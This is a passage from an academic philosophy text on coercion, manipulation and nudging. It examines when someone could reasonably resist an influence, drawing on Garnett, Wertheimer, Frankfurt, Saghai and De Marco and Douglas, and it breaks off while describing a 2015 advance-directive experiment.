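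The main objection to the personal standard is that it is too subjective. Garnett considers someone who has lived in extreme luxury and regards a middle income as an unthinkable hardship. On his account, a threat to reduce her to a middle income could subject her to another's will. He suspects that people resist this conclusion either because they are still thinking about whether she has an excuse, or because they find her so hard to empathise with that they treat her horror as a mere preference.

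I think he is right about the case as he describes it. But real people often say they could not live without something and then manage well without it, so the personal standard will be hard to apply. We would need to know whether she sees a middle income as unbearable or just strongly dislikes the idea.

A person's values can also make an offer easier to refuse. Garnett imagines a very poor man who has come to value the struggle of a life in poverty and would not see turning down money as a loss. Provided he isn't deceiving himself, offers of money no longer give anyone power over him. Garnett also gives the example of a Franciscan monk, whom financial incentives would not sway. Under an impersonal standard, we would wrongly treat the monk as if he needed the money.

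### Costs and moral judgements

In this condition, "unreasonable" cannot just mean imprudent. Garnett describes a corrupt customs official who threatens to seize one of a very rich traveller's neckties unless he pays a $100 bribe. The tie would cost $110 to replace, so paying is prudent. But the traveller could easily have refused on principle, and Garnett thinks he kept his independence. If refusal were unreasonable whenever it was imprudent, almost any threat that made giving in the prudent choice would control a prudent person.

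A second possibility is that "unreasonable" expresses a moral judgement about what the person ought to have done. Suppose a gunman threatens to break a clerk's arm unless the clerk opens the safe, and on another day threatens to break it unless he shoots a colleague. Most of us would excuse the clerk for opening the safe but expect him to accept a broken arm rather than kill someone. If that moral judgement decided whether he was controlled, he would be under the gunman's control when he opened the safe and independent when he shot his colleague, although the same threat moved him both times. When we judge whether he was controlled, how bad it would be to refuse should not depend on what he was told to do.

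Garnett's formal wording avoids most of this problem because it mentions only the consequences B would suffer by refusing. But the condition depends on whether B *believes* that those consequences make refusal unreasonable, which gives a strange result for people with demanding principles. A resistance fighter may think that no amount of pain would make it unreasonable to stay silent. When she breaks under torture and names her friends, she still thinks she should have held out. On a literal reading, she meets the condition, which implies that she was never subject to her torturer's will.

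The best repair is probably to use her beliefs about what would happen if she refused and how bad it would be for her, and to apply a separate threshold for whether that is bad enough. She thinks the pain would be appalling, so she is subject to her torturer's will even though she also thinks she ought to have borne it. This repair fits Garnett's informal version of the condition better than his formal one, because we can think that refusing would have been admirable and also that nobody could reasonably have expected it of her. It is also close to his 2018 account, which relies on B's beliefs about how bad the alternatives are. Choosing the threshold still requires us to judge which losses matter in a life, but not who has wronged whom.

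Alan Wertheimer's theory of coercion does require such a decision. In *Legal and Extra-Legal Voluntariness*, Wertheimer (1983) holds that a person agrees to something involuntarily if and only if the other party compels her to agree and it is wrong of him to do so. Suppose a patient sues a doctor for $1,000,000, and the doctor offers $200,000 to settle and threatens a long trial otherwise. The patient may feel she has no choice, but her agreement is voluntary because the doctor has done nothing wrong. A gunman's victim is under similar pressure, but her agreement is involuntary because the gunman has no right to apply it. Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) develops this two-part theory at length.

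Two cases that Garnett takes from the book show why the theory is attractive. In both, someone urgently needs medicine. In the first, a private pharmacist sells it to him for a fair price of $50. In the second, a public pharmacist who is supposed to supply it for free demands a $50 bribe. The customer seems entitled to his money back only in the second case. The consequences of refusing cannot explain this difference, since in both cases he would keep his $50 and go without the medicine.

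The test would be circular if refusal were unreasonable only when the threat is wrongful. A natural explanation of why it is wrong for a boss to threaten his worker's livelihood is that he subjects her will to his. But the test is supposed to help us decide whether he does that. We would have to know that the threat was wrong to decide whether it controlled her, and know that it controlled her to decide whether it was wrong.

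Wertheimer avoids this kind of circularity by insisting that his two tests are independent. A proposal can't be wrongful simply because it compels someone, or "wrongful compulsion" would be redundant. He can say instead that the gunman's proposal is wrongful because the wallet isn't his, and that the public pharmacist's is wrongful because the customer was entitled to free medicine.

This works for his purpose, which is to explain when agreements bind people, and he says that a different account applies when no agreement is involved. As an account of control, though, this one would give the wrong results. Garnett's example is a man who often drives drunk and stops only because a new law threatens him with a fair penalty. The government doesn't wrong him, but it gets him to do what it wants by threatening him. The customs official, by contrast, wrongs the traveller without controlling him.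 Garnett concludes that there are two concepts of coercion, one that picks out a wrong and one that picks out something bad for the person coerced. The reasonable-resistance condition belongs with the second.

Philosophers disagree in a similar way about whether poor workers choose their jobs voluntarily. Robert Nozick held in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a worker who must take a bad job or starve still chooses it voluntarily, provided that everyone who limited his options acted within their rights. G. A. Cohen replied in *Self-Ownership, Freedom and Equality* (1995) that defining freedom by rights in this way implies that a justly imprisoned murderer has not lost his freedom. By contrast, Serena Olsaretti argues in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004) that a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it because she has no acceptable alternative, regardless of how her alternatives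 came to be so bad.

On the repaired version of the condition, having an acceptable alternative is very close to being able to refuse reasonably. The difference is that Garnett judges a person's needs partly from that person's own point of view, while Olsaretti treats needs as objective. On both views, a person can lack an acceptable alternative without being subject to another's will, since a flood can also leave a worker without one.

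### A bluff that the victim believes

A robber points a convincing toy gun at a woman and demands her wallet. Refusing would be safe, but she doesn't know that. A standard based on the actual consequences of refusing would imply that she could reasonably refuse and so is independent, which is clearly wrong. Garnett makes the same point with a highwayman who has a real gun but would have died of a heart attack if his victim had refused. The victim was safe, but he was still coerced into giving up his money. Joel Feinberg's account also allows for bluffing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*.

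An impersonal standard can avoid this mistake if it is based on what an ordinary person would have believed. It then gives the wrong result only for gullible people. If the gun were made of bright orange plastic and the woman still thought it was real, an ordinary person's doubts wouldn't help her. The robber would still have frightened her into handing over her wallet, as he intended. The personal standard gets this case right because it is based on what she believed.

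But going by beliefs alone would count too much as control. If the boss politely asks an anxious worker to come in on Saturday, she may wrongly think that he will sack her if she says no. Refusing then seems to her far too much to ask, but he hasn't threatened her. In a later account, Garnett deals with such cases by also considering how the other person got her to act. You are subject to someone's will if he sabotages a bridge, or lies that it is unsafe, to make you change your route, but not if he warns you that it is unsafe and you take another route. If he lies but the bridge turns out to be unsafe after all, he has accidentally warned you and failed to control you.

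By the same reasoning, the polite boss does not control the worker if her fear has nothing to do with anything he meant to convey. But if he regularly sacked people who turned him down, her fear would be a response to the real consequences of refusing him. Her situation would then be more like that of the wife who has to work around her husband's rages, even if the boss didn't mean his request as a threat.

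### A generous offer to someone desperate

In Garnett's main example of an offer that controls someone, a man in extreme poverty accepts $1,000 for one of his kidneys, far below the market price, because he sees no other way to avoid starving. The buyer did not make him poor. If the man has no right to the buyer's money, a theory like Wertheimer's implies that the buyer doesn't coerce him. Many philosophers have also thought that coercion requires a threat, a view that Stevens (1988) sets out to refute in *Coercive Offers*.

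Many theories of coercion compare a person's situation with a baseline, which is roughly how things stood before the proposal. Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, associates this approach with theories that focus on how the coerced person's situation changes. Measured against such a baseline, the kidney seller loses nothing by refusing, because he stays poor. The reasonable-resistance condition instead uses a threshold for how bad things would be if he refused, and he falls below it because he would starve. A rich banker who lost half her bonus would fall below her baseline but stay well above the threshold, so her boss does not control her by threatening to cut it.

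The threshold gives the same result whatever the buyer offers. If he offered a million dollars, Garnett says, the seller would be just as coerced, although it would be much harder to claim that the buyer exploited him. Accepting the money could be very good for the seller overall, but he would still be doing what the buyer wants because he would starve if he refused. The personal and impersonal standards give the same result here, since starvation is terrible for nearly anyone. They would differ only for someone like the man who values poverty.

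A moralised baseline, which compares an offer with what the person making it owes, fits some desperate offers better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a passer-by who demands an exorbitant sum to rescue a drowning woman, though the rescue would be easy and riskless. If he owes her the rescue for nothing, his demand counts as a threat to leave her worse off than she should be; otherwise it is only an offer. Whether it is a threat or an offer may well determine whether she has to pay him afterwards, but it makes no difference to what she can do while she is in the water.

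Judging resistance by how much a person would lose by refusing also has an awkward consequence. The private pharmacist's customer would lose too much by refusing, so the reasonable-resistance condition doesn't keep him independent, even though he pays a fair price. Garnett accepts that competition can restore independence, because a worker with two acceptable job offers is subject to neither employer's will, and the same should be true of a customer with two pharmacies. But it would be surprising if everyone who bought medicine from the only pharmacy in town were under the pharmacist's control.

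Whether Garnett has to say this depends on the conformity-of-wills condition. On his 2018 test, the pharmacist wants to make money and the customer wants to get well, so their reasons differ and the pharmacist's will is foreign to the customer. On the earlier test, most customers would not object to a pharmacist's intention to sell them medicine at a fair price, so they remain independent. The earlier test handles this case better, but it is less clear about the kidney. The starving seller may be glad that the buyer made an offer, but also resent him for demanding a kidney when he could have just given him the money. Whether the seller endorses the buyer's intention depends on whether he compares it with no offer or with a gift, and Garnett doesn't tell us which comparison to use.

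## When a psychological influence can be resisted

So far, the test for whether someone could reasonably have refused has been what consequences she would have faced for refusing. This does not help much with psychological influences. The surgeon who quotes a survival rate attaches no penalty to saying no, and neither does the boss who makes his worker feel guilty.

One could count her guilt as a harm, since she will feel terrible all weekend if she stays at home, but this works only for influences that are unpleasant to resist. Nobody suffers for ignoring the order in which a cafeteria displays its food. For the broad reading to cover these cases, we have to ask whether the person was able to resist and how hard it would have been.

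### Failing to resist and being unable to

Harry Frankfurt's *Coercion and Moral Responsibility* (1973) makes coercion depend on a person's ability to resist. According to a 2026 handout for an ethics course, Frankfurt distinguishes coercion from duress. Someone who hands over her wallet because a beating would be worse acts under duress, but she has made a sensible choice and is still responsible for it. A threat coerces her only if it works through a desire that she cannot control and would rather not be moved by. Frankfurt's example is a man with a pathological terror of bees, who learns that a bee will sting him unless he does a certain thing. He may think it more reasonable to put up with the sting, but his fear makes him comply anyway. Frankfurt thinks offers can coerce people too. A man might wish that he didn't care about fame and still be unable to turn down an offer that would make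 him famous.

In these cases, being able to refuse is different from having little to lose by refusing. The robbery victim is able to refuse, but nobody could expect her to accept what she would lose. The man who fears bees would lose little by refusing, and he knows it, but he can't bring himself to refuse.

Frankfurt and Garnett are trying to explain different things. Frankfurt compares two men who take the right fork, one because someone threatens to start an avalanche on the left fork and the other because he sees that an avalanche is about to come down there. He finds no reason to call either man less free than the other, but on Garnett's account only the first could be subject to another's will. An irresistible desire therefore can't be enough for control. At most, it shows that a person whom someone else was influencing could not resist.

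It is also hard to know when a desire is irresistible. The worker came in on Saturday because she felt guilty, but this shows only that she didn't resist the guilt. Gary Watson's *Skepticism about Weakness of Will* (1977) argues that the difference between failing to resist and being unable to is less clear than it looks. On the usual view, a weak-willed person could have acted on her better judgement and a compulsive person could not. But if the weak-willed person could have, why didn't she? If she decided that resisting wasn't worth the effort, she seems to have changed her judgement. If she underestimated the effort, she made a different kind of mistake. The remaining explanation is that she was unable to resist, which was supposed to be true only of the compulsive person.

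Watson's own proposal compares weak-willed and compulsive people with a norm of self-control. A weak-willed person gives in to a desire that she could have resisted if she had developed normal capacities for self-control. A compulsive person has a desire that even those capacities would not have enabled her to resist. We think people ought to have these capacities, and we hold people responsible for acquiring them, so "normal" means more than "average" here.

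We hoped to use ability to explain when one can reasonably expect someone to resist. But on Watson's view, we can't say who acts from compulsion until we have decided how much self-control we can reasonably expect of people.

Watson's norm also seems to be the wrong one for deciding who controls whom. If the worker gives in to guilt that a colleague with ordinary self-control would have resisted, Watson counts her failure as weakness. That may be right when we are deciding whether to blame her, but, as with the night porter, falling short of a standard does not make her any less controlled.

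Mele (1990), in *Irresistible desires*, notes that philosophers often appeal to such desires but have paid relatively little attention to what makes them irresistible, and he calls one popular analysis "fatally flawed". A person's ability to resist also varies with her circumstances. Henden (2013), in *Addictive actions*, cites Mele on this point and gives the example of a compulsive hand washer who usually can't stop herself, but could if someone threatened to kill her child. This doesn't show that she can stop herself without such a threat. Similarly, the worker would have stayed at home if her house had been on fire, but this doesn't show that she could have resisted the guilt in her actual circumstances.

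The opposite mistake, calling a desire irresistible because someone keeps giving in to it, is just as easy to make. Henden describes a treatment programme that gave cocaine addicts vouchers for drug-free urine tests, which they could exchange for modest goods such as cinema passes and sports equipment. Each further week without drugs raised the value of the vouchers, and a positive test reset it. These addicts abstained significantly more than a control group given traditional counselling and another given vouchers regardless of drug use. In a later study, the share of voucher subjects who were drug-free rose from 60% to almost 80% over the year after the rewards stopped.

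People who enter treatment are probably more motivated than most addicts. Still, if cinema passes can help someone turn down cocaine, few of the feelings manipulators exploit will be irresistible. A test that counted only irresistible influence as control would exempt nearly all everyday manipulation, including most guilt trips.

Henden responds to this evidence by defining compulsion in terms of difficulty. On his view, addictive actions are compulsive because they belong to a habit that the person would find extremely hard to break even if she sincerely tried, although she can refrain. Burdman, in *Recalcitrant Desires in Addiction*, similarly puts less weight on how strong such desires are at a given moment than on how persistently they return. Nagging works in much the same way. The worker could resist each of her boss's requests taken separately, but after easily saying no on Monday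 and Tuesday, she might give in on Friday when her boss asks for the eleventh time.

### From persuasion to control

If what matters is how hard an influence is to resist, influences will differ by degree. In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg describes a "spectrum of force" that covers ways of getting people to act, from outright compulsion, through coercion, to manipulation, persuasion, enticement and simple requests. He puts the line between forcing someone to act and merely getting her to act somewhere around manipulation and persuasion, where the guilt trip and the surgeon's wording would also fall.

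Bioethicists had a practical reason to say more about this region, because a patient's consent is valid only if it is voluntary. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, with Nancy King, developed the most widely used scheme, which places influences on a scale from fully controlling to fully noncontrolling. Coercion, which they define by irresistible threats, is always controlling, and rational persuasion never is. They call nearly everything in between manipulation, a usage that Blumenthal-Barby's *Between Reason and Coercion* (2012) criticizes as too broad. Faden and her colleagues think that whether manipulation undermines autonomy depends on how easily the person could resist it and how far it interferes with her understanding.

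They also regard resistibility as subjective, because a person's psychological vulnerabilities can make the same influence harder for them to resist than for someone else, as Saghai (2013) reports in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*. For public policy, however, they recommend an "objective" test based on how an average or reasonable person would predictably react.

Whether a psychological influence can be resisted again depends on whether we use a personal or an impersonal standard. As with threats, an impersonal standard suits general policies. But if a con man finds a widow who can't hang up on him, he may control her even if most people would have hung up.

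### Saghai's definition

Faden and Beauchamp admitted that they had not analysed what resistance is. Saghai tries to fill this gap to defend the idea of a nudge. Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges must be "easy and cheap to avoid", but also that they have no clear definition of "easily avoided". Sceptics doubt that people can easily avoid an influence that works because they don't stop to think.

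Saghai starts with a condition that he calls substantial noncontrol. A's influence on B meets it if B could easily not do x if she did not want to. An influence is resistible if B is able to oppose the pressure to do x when she doesn't want to do it, and easily resistible if she can oppose it effortlessly. B has this ability if three things are true:

1. She has the capacity to become aware of the pressure to do x.
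2. She has the capacity to inhibit the tendency to do x once the influence has triggered it.
3. No influence or circumstance significantly undermines her relatively effortless use of these capacities.

Nearly all adults have both capacities to some extent, so in practice, whether they can resist an influence depends mostly on the circumstances. Saghai lists time pressure, stress, fatigue, anxiety, distraction, mental overload and submission to perceived authority as the main factors that undermine these capacities.

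Suppose a cafeteria puts the salad at eye level at the start of the queue and the chocolate pudding at the end, where it is hardest to see. A customer who has been looking forward to pudding all morning automatically reaches for a salad. Saghai cites psychological evidence that people unconsciously monitor their automatic responses and become alert when a response does not match their aims, at least if their preferences are strong and settled. So she can notice that she came for pudding. She can also stop reaching, which takes hardly any willpower, and walk to the end of the counter. If nobody is hurrying or misleading her, she can easily resist the placement, so it is a nudge.

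Suppose the customer is a nurse at the end of a double shift, with a queue behind her and her phone ringing. The food is in the same places, but she is much less likely to notice what she is doing or to stop. For her, the placement is closer to what Saghai calls a behavioural prod, which relies on the same quick, shallow thinking as a nudge and leaves the same options open, but substantially controls the person. So we can't tell from the technique alone whether something is a nudge.

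A customer who has no idea what she wants is harder to classify. The test of easy resistibility is whether she could easily avoid the salad if she didn't want it, but she is indifferent. Saghai concludes that the test does not apply to influences that create a preference where the person had none, and that such influences are not nudges. But indifferent customers may well be the ones the placement affects most, since they have no reason to look for anything else. If so, the salad's placement, the standard example of a nudge, would not count as a nudge for many of the people it influences.

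The surgeon's wording is also harder to resist under this definition than one might expect. Converting a 90% survival rate into a 10% fatality rate is easy, but a patient deciding about an operation is probably anxious and inclined to defer to the surgeon. Both anxiety and deference are on Saghai's list. The guilt trip raises a different problem, because the worker can easily see that her boss is pressuring her but may find it hard to keep the guilt from affecting what she does.

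De Marco argues on the *Practical Ethics* blog that resisting an influence differs from resisting someone's attempt to influence you, although we rarely notice because the two usually go together. He imagines a confused cafeteria manager who wants to sell more pudding and puts the salad at eye level because he thinks people avoid food placed there. On the natural view that resisting a nudge means doing something other than what the nudger intended, customers would resist by not buying pudding. But the placement pushes them towards salad, just as it would if the manager had chosen it by flipping a coin.

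To control someone, a person must get her to do roughly what he wanted, not just influence her. Suppose the confused manager's placement of the food leads a customer to take the salad, which is not what he wanted. The placement has influenced her, but she is not subject to his will, however hard it was to resist. The reasonable-resistance condition is therefore needed only when an attempt to influence someone works roughly as intended.

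### The objections of 2013

The journal that published Saghai's paper also published several commentaries on it. Welch (2013), in *Shifting the concept of nudge*, argues that the definition covers only influences that go against what a person already prefers. This would exclude what Thaler and Sunstein call libertarian paternalism, which steers people towards choices they themselves judge to be better while leaving them free to choose otherwise. Welch also argues that Saghai's definition of an easily resistible influence is inconsistent with his definition of the ability to resist easily. The two do seem to differ, since the first depends on what B would do if she did not want to do x, while the second is a list of capacities and circumstances that does not include what she wants.

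In his reply, *The concept of nudge and its moral significance*, Saghai stands by his understanding of nudges but rephrases it. A's influence on B is now substantially noncontrolling if B can easily resist it. B can easily resist if and only if no influences or circumstances weaken the capacities she needs to oppose A's pressure, or significantly undermine her relatively effortless use of them. This version drops the phrase "if she did not want to". Saghai redescribes the two capacities as recognising a conflict between one's goals and what one is about to do, and resolving it. He adds that some of this recognition may be unconscious, which bears on the wider dispute over whether people must notice an influence to resist it.

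He also denies that his view rules out libertarian paternalism. A nudge can help someone do what she already wants, for example by giving generic drugs by default to patients who would be happy to buy them but don't know their names. He concedes to Welch that influences that create new preferences may or may not be easy to resist.

The revision seems to be an improvement, but it can't be taken quite literally. It seems to imply that a small child can easily resist a clever advert if nothing has weakened her capacities to resist or interfered with their use, even though she may never have had those capacities. Saghai presumably assumes that B has the capacities to begin with, as his original definition required.

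In his commentary *Lying and Nudging* (2013), Gerald Dworkin objects that talk of an "ability to easily resist" overlooks the difference between having a capacity and exercising it. For example, when the worker's boss makes up a story about how the team will suffer, the worker is as good at spotting and resisting pressure as she was before, but if she believes the story, she has no reason to use these abilities. Saghai accepts that deception need not weaken the capacities, which is why his revised definition also mentions interference with their use. He agrees with Dworkin that whether people can easily resist a particular deception is an empirical question.

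The commentators disagreed about a real experiment in which researchers led people to believe, falsely, that they had loved asparagus the first time they tried it as children. The participants then reported liking asparagus more, wanting it more and being willing to pay more for it. In *Why couldn't I be nudged to dislike a Big Mac?*, Bovens says he could easily recognise the pressure in being told he used to like asparagus, even if he didn't know it was false. Saghai replies that the researchers also designed the experiment to hide the pressure, by presenting their questionnaires as part of a study of personality and food preferences.

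Saghai seems to be right about the experiment, but Bovens has identified a real problem. The worker may see clearly that her boss is trying to make her feel guilty and still believe his story about the team, because she doesn't know which of his claims to ignore.

Bovens also thinks that "if she did not want to" must refer to a second-order desire, which is a desire about one's own desires. Suppose a very successful advertising campaign gets someone to drink Coke. The test is whether she could resist her desire for Coke if she wanted not to be moved by it. On the most obvious interpretation of the phrase, nearly every influence would be easy to resist, because she would have bought a Pepsi if she had wanted one.

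Bovens imagines a health campaign so effective that people who used to eat a Big Mac for breakfast can no longer bring themselves to, even if they want to. He also imagines a campaign against child abuse, after which parents who used to hit their children in a rage say they would now be unable to. On this interpretation of Saghai's test, both campaigns seem to be substantially controlling, but Bovens can't see anything wrong with them. He thinks we should judge a campaign by how it changes people, not by whether they could still act as they used to.

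Saghai replies, in part, that he never claimed that substantial control makes an influence wrong. He thinks such control matters morally mainly when the choice is important to people's ability to direct their own lives, and that even then it can be justified. This fairly answers the charge that his view condemns good campaigns. But it leaves open whether the reformed parents are really under anyone's control, and it would be strange to say that they are.

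There are two better ways to avoid that conclusion. The first, which Mele's point about circumstances suggests, is to consider whether the parents could resist at the time somebody was trying to influence them. They cannot hit their children now, but they may have been able to ignore the campaign while it was running. The second is to apply the other condition in Garnett's account. Most of these parents would endorse the intention to change them by such means, so they would count as independent even if they could not have resisted the campaign. Bovens's examples are therefore more of a problem for someone who relies on resistibility alone.

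### Influences that usually work and are easy to resist

Nudges matter to governments because they change what large numbers of people do. But most people may go along with an influence even when they could easily resist it, so how often people resist is a different question from whether they could.

Saghai defines a nudge partly by its success, which means only that it makes people more likely to do something. Suppose 20 out of 100 customers take the salad when it is on the bottom shelf and 60 take it when it is at eye level. The placement makes a difference to about 40 people. The figures would be the same whether those people didn't much mind what they ate and could easily have had pudding, or were tired and rushed and found salad on their trays before they had thought about it.

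To tell these cases apart, the manager would need to know what happens to people who want something else. He could ask customers a week in advance what they like for lunch, and then see what the pudding lovers take. The placement is probably easy to resist if nearly all of them still get their pudding, but probably not if half of them leave with a salad and are surprised when they sit down. Asking them at the door would be less informative, because the question would make them think about their choice. Similarly, the cocaine vouchers show that many addicts can abstain when they have regular tests and an immediate reward, which is weaker evidence about what they can do without either.

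An influence that rarely works may still be very hard to resist for the few people it affects. A phone scam might fool only one person in ten thousand but leave that person almost no chance of seeing through it. The average effect of an influence is therefore a poor guide to whether people can resist it, and experiments that measure only how far an AI system shifts people's opinions have the same problem.

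Success rates are still some evidence, provided we know that people tried to resist. If most of the people who dislike an influence and try to resist it give in, the obvious explanation is that it is hard to resist.

### Willpower and know-how

Later discussions of nudging distinguish two ways an influence can be easy to resist. On the resilience-based reading, it puts so little psychological pressure on the person that she needs no special fortitude or effort to act against it. On the skill-based reading, she needs no special psychological skills to resist it. Saghai had already expressed both ideas, requiring resistance to be relatively effortless and saying that we should not expect people to have acquired unusually high skills.

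The two readings can lead to different conclusions. Resisting a guilt trip takes no special knowledge, but it can take a lot of nerve. A misleading graph applies no pressure. A reader who knows to check the axis can dismiss it in seconds, but one who doesn't may have no defence at all. It seems best to require both kinds of ease, since someone who lacks either has little chance of resisting. The distinction also affects what would help. A lesson in reading graphs would protect the graph's reader, but telling the worker how guilt trips work might do very little for her.

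Skills and willpower also vary between people, so a policy can be a nudge for some and a prod for others. Saghai assesses policies by their effect on the average person, but he grants that a health campaign may affect more vulnerable people more strongly. He holds health promoters responsible for such effects if they could reasonably have predicted them. For deciding who is under whose control, it seems better to say directly that the campaign controls the vulnerable people, provided they would not endorse it, and does not control the others.

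The reasonable-resistance condition probably shouldn't require that an influence be easy to resist, though. Suppose a friend keeps pressing the worker to lend him money, and she has to grit her teeth for a minute before she can say no. Most people would say that she could reasonably be expected to refuse. If she gives in one evening because she can't be bothered to argue, it is hard to believe that he has taken control of her. It would be less reasonable to expect her to resist an influence if she had to grit her teeth every day for a year, and neither Saghai's definition nor Garnett's condition specifies where the limit lies between these two cases.

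## Whether a person must be able to notice an influence in order to resist it

Saghai's definition of easy resistance starts with the capacity to become aware of the pressure. It seems natural that nobody can resist an influence she doesn't know about. If so, this limits the broad reading of the reasonable-resistance condition. Someone with no real chance of noticing an influence could never count as independent of it under that condition, so her independence would depend entirely on whether she would endorse the influence.

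De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, argue that it is false. They piece together an argument that many writers on nudging seem to rely on:

1. A nudge is permissible only if it is easy to resist.
2. A nudge is easy to resist only if the person can easily become aware of it.
3. A person can easily become aware of a nudge only if it is transparent.
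4. So a nudge is permissible only if it is transparent.

Most writers accept only a weaker version of the first premise, that being hard to resist counts against a nudge but need not rule it out. They tend to accept the second premise without weakening it. Saghai builds it into his definition, and Blumenthal-Barby, in *Good Ethics and Bad Choices* (2021), finds it hard to see "how someone could easily avoid something they are unaware of". The first premise concerns only when nudging is permissible, while the second also matters to the separate question of whether nudging controls anyone.

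### What there is to notice

In the Saturday rota example, the boss has already written in the worker's name. The worker could notice that her name is there, that people tend to leave such things as they are, or that her boss wrote her name in for that reason. De Marco and Douglas call these environmental facts, effect facts and nudger facts, respectively. The worker can see the first at a glance without knowing the other two.

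The facts can also be more or less specific. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch want governments to tell people about their efforts to exploit flaws in human decision-making, and a general announcement might be enough. But Bovens wants a watchful person to be able to spot each nudge.

"Transparent" also has several meanings, of which De Marco and Douglas distinguish four. It can mean that the influencer reveals the facts, that the influencer could reveal them, that the person notices them, or that the person could notice them.

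| | Hypothetical | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure** | The boss would be able or willing to explain and defend the rota. | The boss explains the rota. |
| **Awareness** | The worker could easily work out what the rota is for, at least if she were watchful. | The worker realises what the rota is for. |

The third premise is close to true by definition if "transparent" means hypothetical awareness. It is false if the word means actual awareness, since people can fail to notice things they could easily have noticed. It is also false if the word means disclosure, since Cass Sunstein could presumably spot a nudge in a cafeteria without anyone pointing it out. Telling people about a nudge can still help those who know less about nudges than he does, but a boss's mere willingness to explain his rota doesn't help a worker who never asks.

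### Jacob and Liliana

De Marco and Douglas mainly dispute the second premise. In their example, Giovanni runs a company and wants his staff to buy the more expensive, unhealthy snacks in the cafeteria, so he secretly has them put at eye level. Jacob has avoided unhealthy food for years because he wants an athletic body. He sees the snacks, looks for something healthier and takes that. Liliana is on a diet, and the chocolate pudding tempts her a little, partly because of where it is. She reminds herself why she is dieting and that one exception will make the next one easier, then takes a salad.

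Neither person knows that the position of the food might affect their choice, or that Giovanni arranged it, and neither could easily have found out. De Marco and Douglas think that both people still resisted the nudge easily. If that is right, the second premise is false.

Someone might object that Jacob didn't resist, because he felt no temptation and made no effort. Liliana's case is meant to answer this objection, since she did both. The objector could then say that her effort shows that resisting wasn't easy for her. But if resistance requires effort, and even a little effort means that resisting isn't easy, it is hard to see what could count as easy resistance.

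Another objection is that Liliana resisted only the craving that the nudge had strengthened, without making it any weaker. De Marco and Douglas change the story so that she pictures the pudding as mud and her craving fades, though she still knows nothing about Giovanni.

The most serious objection is that resisting a nudge requires intending to act against it. De Marco and Douglas compare Liliana to Lois Lane, who intends to meet Clark Kent and so meets Superman, but doesn't intend to meet Superman. Similarly, Liliana acts against the nudge but intends only to avoid the pudding. If resistance required an intention to act against the nudge, the second premise would be true, because nobody can intend to oppose a nudge she doesn't know about.

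They reply by distinguishing intentional resistance, which requires this intention, from contrary-act resistance, which doesn't. They accept that both exist but doubt that the intentional kind matters much morally. Suppose Giovanni had good motives and put healthy food at eye level instead. A customer who is unaware of this thinks for a moment and easily takes the pudding she would have taken anyway. She could not have resisted intentionally, but it is hard to believe that this gives Giovanni a strong reason to leave the food where it was.

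Their reply is about permissibility, but the same seems true of control. Suppose the worker stays away on Saturday because her sister is getting married, and never notices that her boss is trying to make her feel guilty. He has failed to get her to come in, even though she didn't set out to defy him, so on Garnett's account she is not subject to his will.

The examples do less damage to Saghai's view than they first appear to. In his reply to his critics, he described the first capacity as recognising a conflict between one's goals and what one is about to do. Liliana does this when she realises that the pudding is tempting her, and Jacob presumably would have done so if he had found himself reaching for one. The examples show that people can resist a temptation without knowing where it came from, but not that they could resist it if they were unable to notice, even dimly, that they were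 about to do something they didn't want to do.

Deception is different, as Dworkin pointed out in objecting to Saghai. If Giovanni put up a sign falsely describing the pudding as sugar-free, Liliana would feel no conflict unless she had reason to doubt the sign. Knowing about the source of an influence therefore matters most when the influence changes the beliefs or goals that people use to check their impulses.

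### Does Jacob resist the nudge?

De Marco and Douglas don't give a full account of resistance, but they offer a sufficient condition. Someone who encounters a nudge resists it if she intentionally acts, or refrains from acting, contrary to what the nudge is meant to get people to do. A driver who ticks a box to opt out of the organ donor register resists the default of being on it. A customer who has a fatal stroke while looking at the salad does not resist the salad's placement, even though he never buys any.

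This condition seems too generous. Suppose Giovanni puts up a poster in Italian to encourage people to try the tiramisu, and a customer who reads no Italian buys an apple. She has encountered the poster and intentionally done something contrary to its purpose, but it would be odd to say that she resisted it, because it had no effect on her.

Jacob may be in the same position. Parmer (2022), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, holds that nudging works through people's dispositions to decide by particular rules of thumb. A nudge is a feature of the environment that enables such a disposition. A person is nudged when the disposition is triggered, and she performs a nudged action when it shows in what she does. On this view, Liliana is probably nudged but doesn't perform the nudged action, while Jacob may not be nudged at all. De Marco and Douglas suggest in a note that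 readers with this worry could restrict their condition to nudges that increase a person's motivation. Liliana would still meet it, but Jacob might not.

If Jacob does resist, settled habits and values can make an influence resistible, and we could reasonably expect someone to resist an influence she would never notice. On the broad reading, hidden influences could then leave people independent just because of their habits and values. But this kind of resistance would be very specific. If Giovanni started promoting overpriced salads in the same way, Jacob might pick one up without thinking about it.

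If the nudge doesn't affect Jacob, he is still independent, but because Giovanni hasn't got him to do anything, not because he could have resisted. The case against the second premise would then depend on Liliana, who at least noticed that she was tempted. It would remain unclear whether people can resist influences they don't feel at all, and many defaults may be influences of this kind.

This second answer seems better. The reasonable-resistance condition matters only for people who give way, and neither Jacob nor Liliana does. Liliana would be a more useful case if, on another day, she noticed the temptation, couldn't be bothered to remind herself of her diet, and took the pudding when she could easily have left it. If she would resent what Giovanni did, the two readings differ about her, as they did about the guilty worker, and only the broad one counts her as independent. We can learn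 little about her from Jacob's case, because he is protected by a habit she doesn't have.

### Telling people about a nudge before they choose

De Marco and Douglas also consider a weaker second premise, that being able to notice a nudge tends to make it easier to resist. They doubt this too, partly because of experiments on Bovens's conjecture that nudges of this kind "typically work best in the dark".

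Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), asked Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records what treatment someone wants if they become too ill to say. (The paper gives the number of participants as 758 in one place and 1,027 in another.) Some received a form with answers already ticked in favour of prolonging life, and others a form ticked in favour of comfort. The researchers explained the defaults to half the participants beforehand and to the rest afterwards. They also said that other participants had the opposite default, so nobody had reason to treat the ticks as advice.

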